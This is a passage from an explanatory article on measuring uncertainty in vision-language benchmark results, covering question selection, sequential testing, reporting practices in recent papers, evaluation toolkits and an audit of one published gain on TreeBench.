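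If the same ratios held on V* Bench, repeating each question would help, though not always enough. With single answers and 20% disagreement, the benchmark's minimum detectable gain is about nine points. On MATH-500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. If it were exactly half on V* Bench, unlimited repetition would lower the detectable gain to about four points. The ratio was about one sixth in an experiment that compared two training runs from the same starting model on SWE-bench Verified, and at that ratio the detectable gain on V* Bench would fall to 1.5 points.

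Such ratios may not hold for a vision-language benchmark, so they need to be measured there. A model that misreads a small sign may misread it the same way every time, and then averaging its answers does not help. Two answers per question are enough for an estimate, but its precision depends on the calculation. One method is to run the benchmark five times and take the variance of the five total scores. Another is to calculate the variance of the five answers to each question and average over the questions. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions, the first estimate had about 500 times the variance of the second. Its typical error was about 70 per cent of the true value, compared with 3 per cent for the second.

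Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for averaging several answers to each question. If a model's chances of success on two-option questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Miller points out that at temperature 0 the model gets every question above 50% right and every question below it wrong. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging can no longer reduce it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, agree with this: questions were the larger source of noise at temperature 0.2 and answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

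### Scoring by answer probabilities

When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, a tester can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter as its score. This probability is the model's expected score on the question, so a single pass can give the same result as averaging endless repetitions. The model with chances of 90%, 60% and 30% would score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the variance within questions would be zero.

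Another method also uses probabilities but lacks this advantage. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluations that count an answer as correct if the model gives the reference option the highest probability of all the options. This again produces a right-or-wrong score, as at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues consider no single scoring method best, but they insist that all models in a comparison be scored the same way.

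The single-pass method doesn't work for reasoning models, because they write a long text before they answer and the probability of the final letter depends on that text. Such a model might read a price tag as $18 in one attempt and give 99% probability to the wrong letter, then read it as $13 in the next and give 99% to the right one. The tester would need to repeat the question many times and average the results. The same applies to models that choose where to zoom before answering. A tester could forbid the reasoning, but the score would then describe a way of using the model that few people would choose. Some companies also don't reveal their models' probabilities.

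### Choosing informative questions

Another approach is to keep only the questions that provide the most information about a model. Its main purpose is to save computing time on large collections, but people who build these subsets also claim that a few well-chosen questions can provide as much information as a much larger set.

In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi and colleagues used the results of 27 models, with 1 to 10 billion parameters each, to choose questions for a benchmark called DatBench. They ranked each question by the *point-biserial correlation* between whether a model got it right and the model's overall ability. This correlation is high if strong models get the question right and weak ones get it wrong, and negative if weak models do better. They kept the highest-ranked questions and reserved up to 20% of each subset for valid questions that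 none of the 27 models could answer. Evaluating a model on DatBench is on average 13 times faster than on the original datasets.

Zhang and colleagues chose questions for LMMs-Eval Lite by their content instead. They used existing encoders to turn each image and question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions lie close together. They then looked for a subset that leaves no question far from a chosen one. The usual way to approximate such a subset is to start with one question and repeatedly add the question farthest from all those already chosen. Suzuki and Ozawa (2025) used this rule, called farthest point sampling, to build ResampledBench in *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*.

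| Subset | Size or speed | Reported agreement with the full data | Models behind that figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatBench | 13 times faster on average, up to 50 times | About 90% of "discriminative power" from 40% of the questions | 27, with 1 to 10 billion parameters |
| LMMs-Eval Lite | 15 datasets, with those above 1,500 questions shortened | Correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 on four datasets | Six versions of LLaVA |
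| ResampledBench | 1,000 of 93,996 questions | Rank correlation of 0.969 | 27, with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters |

DatBench's discriminative power is the sum of the questions' correlations. The 90% comes from the same 27 models that determined the ranking, so it is probably too high for other models. With 27 models, the correlation of an uninformative question would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Picking the highest correlations therefore favours lucky questions, just as picking the best of many variants favours lucky models. Wang makes a related objection to filtering in general, which is that when answers are noisy, a weak model will sometimes beat a strong one on a good question.

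DatBench also widens the range of models' scores on general image questions, from 65–80% on the original benchmarks to 10–65%. This makes differences easier to see but is not in itself better evidence, because removing questions on which two models tie widens the gap between them without changing the exact p-value. Selecting questions adds statistical power only if it increases the number of discordant questions the models answer.

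The correlations for LMMs-Eval Lite are based on very few models. With six models, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues kept the full MME because the correlation for its subset was low. They say that the Lite version is for quick feedback during training, not for full comparisons between model families.

Much of farthest point sampling's large apparent advantage over random sampling on ResampledBench may come from how the benchmarks were weighted. Random sampling reached a correlation of only 0.836, but Suzuki and Ozawa's target was the average of a model's ranks on 26 benchmarks, weighted equally, while their random samples included more questions from large benchmarks. When they sampled only from the 13 or so benchmarks that agreed best with the average, random sampling reached 0.964 and farthest point sampling 0.969. They also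 found slightly lower agreement with 5,000 chosen questions than with 1,000, which they attribute to distortions in the encoders' measure of similarity.

### Why a matching ranking is not enough

A rank correlation of 0.97 does not show that 1,000 chosen questions are as good as 94,000, because a high correlation is easy to reach when the models differ widely. Suppose six models have true accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 81%. A subset that swaps the top two still has a rank correlation of 0.94, although it gets the only difficult comparison wrong. Among 27 models, a correlation of 0.969 allows a typical shift of about two places. Joshi and colleagues call rank correlation a "low-bar" measure because even random subsets quickly score well on it.

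Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores on a full benchmark must be for a subset of its questions to rank them in the same order at least 80% of the time. They used results from hundreds of language models on four text benchmarks. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no selection method reached 80% for models less than 3.5 points apart. For models two points apart, no method ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

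Selecting questions helped on the smallest subsets, but from about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with the more elaborate methods. The limits were most obvious for models of similar size. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of the pairs were at most five points apart, too close for any 25-question subset to order reliably. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably order the 21% of pairs within two points of each other.

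Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is also a much lower standard than detecting a gain. It requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.80 for a significant result with 80% power. A subset that ranks models two points apart correctly exactly 80% of the time therefore has a minimum detectable gain of about 6.7 points.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found random sampling hard to beat in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, which compared selection methods on 70 benchmarks, 16 of them multimodal. When they kept 10% of the questions, a model's score on a random subset differed from its full multimodal score by 2.9 points on average, and the best earlier selection method did no better. Their method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one on which a few models that are cheap to run score closest to their average on a larger pool. It reduced the error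 to 2.6 points and made very large errors rarer.

Ling and colleagues trace the large errors to subsets that are too easy or too hard for all models. BestRand is designed to reduce this shared error, but much of it cancels anyway when two models answer the same questions. Its advantage in estimating a single model's score is therefore only weak evidence that it can tell apart models with similar accuracy.

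### Subsets and new kinds of model

Most selection methods assume that new models will resemble the ones whose results guided the choice of questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this on text benchmarks by leaving out whole model families, such as Qwen or Llama, when choosing 10% of the questions. Almost all methods became slightly less accurate on the family left out. Ling and colleagues also tested new families, later models and models in a different range of scores. In these tests, BestRand's error was on average 21.8% lower than that of competing methods.

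These results suggest a modest loss, but average errors on single scores can hide failures to distinguish close models. Moving to much more capable models is a harder test of the selected questions than moving to a different model family. A question that separates a 2-billion-parameter model from an 8-billion-parameter one may be trivial for leading commercial models, and a question that both models answer correctly doesn't help compare them. Joshi and colleagues expect the most informative questions to change for larger models and longer reasoning, and suggest reselecting them periodically.

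There is little reason to select questions from a set as small as V* Bench. Running all 191 takes little compute, and dropping any risks losing discordant ones.

### Adding questions until the result is clear

A fixed number of questions is wasteful if one model is far ahead. Testing in batches and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 can use fewer questions, but it raises the ordinary test's false-positive rate above 5%. Two equally accurate models already have a 5% chance of showing a significant gap at the first check, and each further check adds another chance of a false positive. Stopping at the first significant result also means that a lucky gap is never tested on more questions, which might have shrunk it.

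The table shows the resulting false-positive rate for equally spaced checks, using the normal approximation. The last column gives the stricter threshold that keeps the overall rate at 5%, following a method the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977.

| Planned checks | False positives when stopping at p < 0.05 | Pocock's threshold for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
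| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |

With no limit on the number of checks, a tester would eventually find a significant difference between any two equally accurate models.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, from the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, applies Pocock's method to vision-language models. The method keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% if the questions are independent, the test statistic is approximately normal and the tester fixes the number of checks in advance. The tester can also stop early for other reasons without raising that chance, such as when the interval is narrow enough, the models are practically equivalent or a useful gain has become unlikely. Adding checks beyond the plan removes the 5% guarantee.

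The paper simulated this using existing results on about 14,400 questions from the Open VLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of vision-language models. The method needed about 20% of the questions to estimate one model's score to within 2.5 points either way. In 1,000 comparisons among the top 50 models, it usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the models were more than two points apart. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, it typically used the full set without reaching a significant result.

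The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. That comparison overstates the advantage of sequential testing, because the sequential method could use up to twelve times as many questions. The fairer comparison is with a fixed test on the full set, which would find slightly more real differences but would never save any questions.

Checking results several times so that a test can stop early raises the maximum number of questions it may need. Detecting a five-point gain at 20% disagreement takes 626 questions with one check and up to about 770 with five. Stopping early also makes gains look too large, since a test is more likely to stop after a lucky batch. The questions must also come in random order, or an early stop might leave out a whole category.

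The paper's experiments start with 600 questions, more than three times as many as V* Bench has, so its savings don't carry over to small benchmarks. The method could still help people building one. A team of radiologists could collect scans in up to four batches of 50 and compare two models after each batch, using Pocock's threshold of 0.018. The team could probably stop after the first batch if the gap were as large as the one between experts and GPT-5, but a comparison between two models a few points apart would still be unresolved after the fourth.

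## What papers report and what a sound report contains

### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure covers text and image benchmarks together and excludes those that require audio or video.

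The 16% is approximate. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their average agreement across all categorical questions was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of papers that account for the choice of questions may be lower than 16%, because the review also counts other kinds of error bar. In its worked example, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, gets credit for a large sample and for standard deviations over several runs, which measure only run noise.

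Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random. For most of the others, as for any hand-picked set, even a correct interval would give only the minimum uncertainty. The review did not cover papers that only claim a gain on an existing benchmark.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist that reviewers can see. According to *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the 2021 version had one question on statistics, which asked whether authors had reported error bars and gave the example of repeating an experiment with different random seeds. The 2026 version asks about error bars "or other appropriate information about the statistical significance of the experiments". Under its guidelines, authors should name the source of variation, such as the split into training and test data, the initialisation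 or the overall run, but the choice of test questions isn't listed separately.

Four vision-language papers from 2026 show that authors read this question differently, though four are too few to show how common each reading is. *AVIS* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) answered "no" because running several seeds on dozens of benchmarks would take too much compute. NeurIPS accepts this reason. A copy of its instructions, titled *paper information checklist*, gives almost the same one as an example of a proper justification.

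The cost of repeated runs explains why a paper doesn't measure run noise, but not why it omits an interval for question-sampling noise, which requires only the score and the number of questions. On TreeBench, one of the paper's image benchmarks, AVIS scored 37.5%. All the TreeBench scores in the paper fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 405, so this is 152 correct answers, with a Wilson interval of 33.0% to 42.3%. Comparing two systems would also require counting wins and losses in answers the authors already had.

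Small test sets are quick enough to run several times. Jeddi and colleagues measured 757 seconds of decoding for 100 questions on one graphics card. At that speed, 405 questions take about 51 minutes, and five runs take a little over four hours.

Xun, Liu and colleagues (*JMed48k*, 2026) also answered "no", but for a different reason. They ran each model once, at temperature 0, on Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions, and described the scores as exact accuracies on a fixed set of questions. That is correct for a claim about those exams, but next year's exams will contain new questions, and the paper also draws conclusions about the healthcare workforce in general.

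Some of its subsets are very small. The scores on public health nurse questions with images are all consistent with a total of 36 questions, so GPT-5's 94.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 91.7% differ by one question. Xun and colleagues also report that removing the images lowered six commercial models' scores by an average of 39.8 points on these questions and 5.7 points on physician questions, a sevenfold difference. If removing the images made all six models miss the same nurse questions, the 95% interval for the 39.8-point drop would run from about 24 to 56 points. The drop is clearly larger on nurse questions, but it could be anywhere from four to ten times as large, even if the 5.7 were exact.

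Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who present a method for compressing vision-language models in *LSVD*, answered "yes" because every score is an average over five seeds. Averaging reduces the noise between runs, but the main results tables don't show how much the runs differed, and adding seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The seeds may also have had no effect on the scores. In the main comparison, all 15 of the method's ScienceQA scores fit a whole number of correct answers out of 2,017, the number of test questions with images. Each average of five differing runs would have only about a one in five chance of fitting, so either the runs gave identical scores or the table shows a single run.

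One compressed model scored 73.67% on these 2,017 questions, against 73.23% for the original, a lead of nine questions. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that compression may reduce hallucinations, but the lead would be statistically significant only if the two versions disagreed on at most 17 questions.

The most informative "yes" comes from *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026). Kale and Bajwa asked five models 6,048 questions about chest X-rays from 4,054 patients. To compare results by sex and age, they resampled whole patients, corrected for all 16 tests and reported a minimum detectable difference of 5.1 points. They found no significant difference, but because they reported that minimum, readers can tell that the study could easily have missed a gap of two or three points.

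Kale and Bajwa give only counts for their main result. Two models detected none of 432 collapsed lungs, while a third detected 67% of them. Readers can calculate the Wilson interval for 0 of 432, which has an upper limit of 0.9%, and the gap between the models is so large that no significance test is necessary.

Recht objects to the checklist's growing statistical demands and describes one research culture as "trying to strangle the more successful one", but he accepts that it makes sense to check whether a result is stable across runs. The LSVD answer supports part of his complaint, because a longer question still did not produce a usable error bar. But small benchmarks need a more specific question. NeurIPS could ask separately for the variation between runs and the interval on the main gain, and accept the computation required as an excuse only for omitting the variation between runs.

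### What the software computes

Authors no longer need to program these statistics themselves. Version 0.6 of the LMMs-Eval toolkit, from early 2026, prints each score with a 95% interval. Its release notes, EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *Releases*, also list clustered standard errors, paired comparisons with a t-test, and power analysis. For a benchmark with several questions per video, the user adds one line to the configuration file to name the field that identifies the video.

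The toolkit prints the usual confidence interval, despite its faults on small test sets. It also measures stability by comparing repeated answers to the same question. Before version 0.6.1, an older cache could return the same stored answer for every repetition, even at a temperature above zero, which would make a model appear perfectly consistent.

Most scorers in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation toolkit, report accuracy and a standard error by default, according to the documentation page *Standard Scorers*. Another page, *Scoring Metrics*, also lists a bootstrap version of the standard error.

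The Python library evalci, released in July 2026, is the closest of the three to what a small benchmark needs. It turns a table of per-question results into one line with the gap, its 95% interval, a paired p-value and the number of questions. It offers the Wilson interval and uses the exact McNemar test when there are fewer than 25 discordant questions. It also corrects for every pair of models compared, including pairs that the paper doesn't mention. It reads the output of two common language-model toolkits directly, and users of other tools can load a plain table. Its quick sample-size formula treats the two models as unrelated, so it usually gives a larger number of questions than a paired test needs.

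Chandrahas applied the library to nine language models on MMLU, a text benchmark with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant, including one of 1.3 points. He regards three as an upper limit because his test was unpaired.

These features show what authors could report, but not how many authors report it. The review's 16% covers papers from before these releases, so it can't show whether the tools have changed reporting. The AVIS and LSVD papers appeared about four months after LMMs-Eval 0.6. Both used a different toolkit, VLMEvalKit, and neither gives an interval in its main results tables.

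### Which format to use

The three tools also differ in what they print. Inspect prints a standard error, which is convenient for combining results because the squared standard errors of independent results add up. But doubling it to get an interval gives the usual formula, with its faults near 100%. The NeurIPS guidelines warn against symmetric error bars that run outside the possible range. They also ask authors to state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Without that information, "90.1 ± 2.2" on V* Bench is ambiguous. If the 2.2 is a standard error, the 95% interval is about twice as wide as the printed range. If it is the spread between training runs, it may give little information about how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. For a small test set, it is safer to report a 95% interval and name the method used to compute it.

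A second disagreement is whether to report a significance threshold or an estimate. The LMMs-Eval documentation recommends comparing each new model with a standard baseline and gives "+2.1% vs Gemini 3.0 Pro (p<0.01)" as an example of how to report a gain. This is better than a score alone, but it omits the gain's confidence interval. If p were exactly 0.01, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 3.7 points. A shared baseline also doesn't establish which of two new models is better, since that takes a paired comparison between those two.

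Significance thresholds are useful when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision or wants to limit false positives across many tests. In a paper about a small benchmark, the accuracy gap and its confidence interval should come first, and the exact p-value can follow.

Frequentist and Bayesian summaries of the same result can sound different. In the *PriorProof* comparison, where the language model had 15 wins and 8 losses, the exact p-value was 0.21. This means that if the two methods were equally accurate, about one comparison in five would be at least this lopsided in either direction. A simple Bayesian analysis, which treats every possible share of wins as equally plausible beforehand, gives a 92% probability that the language model is better. Both calculations are correct, but a reader could easily mistake the 92% for strong evidence.

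Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals for small sets, while evalci offers only frequentist methods. The choice matters less if a paper reports the wins and losses, because readers can then use either approach.

### Auditing a published gain

AVIS aims to save computing without losing accuracy. It discards part of the image data before the language model processes it, and samples one, three, five or seven answers depending on the question, then takes a majority vote. Jeddi and colleagues write that with a similar amount of computing it "consistently outperforms" fixed settings, which treat every question the same way. On TreeBench it scored 37.5%, against 36.8% for the better of two fixed settings in that comparison. An outsider can check this gain in four steps.

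1. *Counts.* Out of 405 questions, 37.5% is 152 correct answers and 36.8% is 149. The lead is three questions, or 0.7 points. The original model, with no image data removed, got 151 right at more than twice the computing cost.

2. *Paired tables.* The paper doesn't give wins and losses, but the totals limit them. The table shows the most favourable case for AVIS, the least favourable one and a case with 20% disagreement.

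| | AVIS got everything right that the fixed setting did | 20% disagreement | No correct answers in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 149 | 110 | 0 |
| Only AVIS right | 3 | 42 | 152 |
| Only the fixed setting right | 0 | 39 | 149 |
| Both wrong | 253 | 214 | 104 |
| Exact p-value | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

A lead of three questions isn't statistically significant in any of these cases. If the two models disagree on 20% of the questions, the 95% confidence interval on the gain runs from −3.6 to +5.1 percentage points.

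3. *Runs.* The paper reports no repeated runs. When AVIS samples several answers, it does so at a temperature of 0.7, so another run would probably give a slightly different score. A change of two or three questions would be enough to remove the lead or double it.

4. *Variants.* Jeddi and colleagues compared many combinations of settings, but on a separate calibration set of 5,000 questions, and then kept the rules fixed. This is good practice, and it makes it less likely that they picked a lucky variant on TreeBench. The choice of competitors matters more here. The paper's main table includes another fixed setting, which discards 75% of the image data and answers once. It got 155 TreeBench questions right, three more than AVIS, and used slightly less computing. The comparison at similar cost leaves it out.

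That second three-question lead is no more significant than the first, so it doesn't show that AVIS is worse. The paper's results as a whole give much stronger evidence for AVIS. It beat the 75% setting on the other 17 of the 18 benchmarks, although it used more computing on all of them. When the methods used similar amounts of computing, AVIS beat both fixed settings on all six benchmarks. On four of the other five, it led the better fixed setting by 1.5 to 2.4 points. On the fifth, MME, which uses a different scale, it led by 53.

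A fair wording of the claim would be: "Using a similar amount of computation, AVIS scored higher than two fixed settings on all six benchmarks tested. On TreeBench, it beat the better of the two by three questions out of 405, and a third fixed setting beat AVIS by three questions. TreeBench is too small to rank these settings. All results come from single runs."

### A model results row

According to the checklist in Bean and colleagues' review, benchmark papers should report the sample size, justify the statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all primary scores. A paper that claims a gain needs a few more entries. The following table lists the fields of one results row vertically, again using the two invented models with 172 and 164 correct answers on V* Bench.

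| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questions and groups | 191 questions on 191 photographs |
| Model A | 172 correct, 90.1% (95% Wilson interval 85.0% to 93.5%) |
| Model B | 164 correct, 85.9% (95% Wilson interval 80.2% to 90.1%) |
| Wins and losses of A | 14 and 6; both right on 158, both wrong on 13 |
| Paired difference | 4.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 8.7, paired formula); exact McNemar p = 0.12 |
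| Minimum detectable gain | 6.5 points at this disagreement rate |
| Runs | One training run per model; one answer per question at temperature 0 |
| Variants tried | Three versions of A; the choice used separate validation questions |
| Grader | Script that compares option letters, version 1.0; no language model |
| Per-question results | Public file with question and image identifiers, both models' answers and scores |

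An author could write from this row that A got eight more questions right than B, and that the data are compatible with anything from a very small loss to a gain of almost nine points. To make a claim about the training methods, the author would need to run each method several times and report every score.

Some entries differ for other benchmarks. For Video-MME, the first field would be 2,700 questions on 900 videos, and the intervals would come from clustered standard errors. For MM-Vet, the grader field would include the exact version of the language model, its prompt and the number of times it graded each answer.

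If space is short, the public file is the most useful entry to keep. For V* Bench it has only 191 lines per model, and a reader can use it to recompute every figure in the row that describes the scores, compare either model with a third one, or regrade the answers when the original grader is no longer available.
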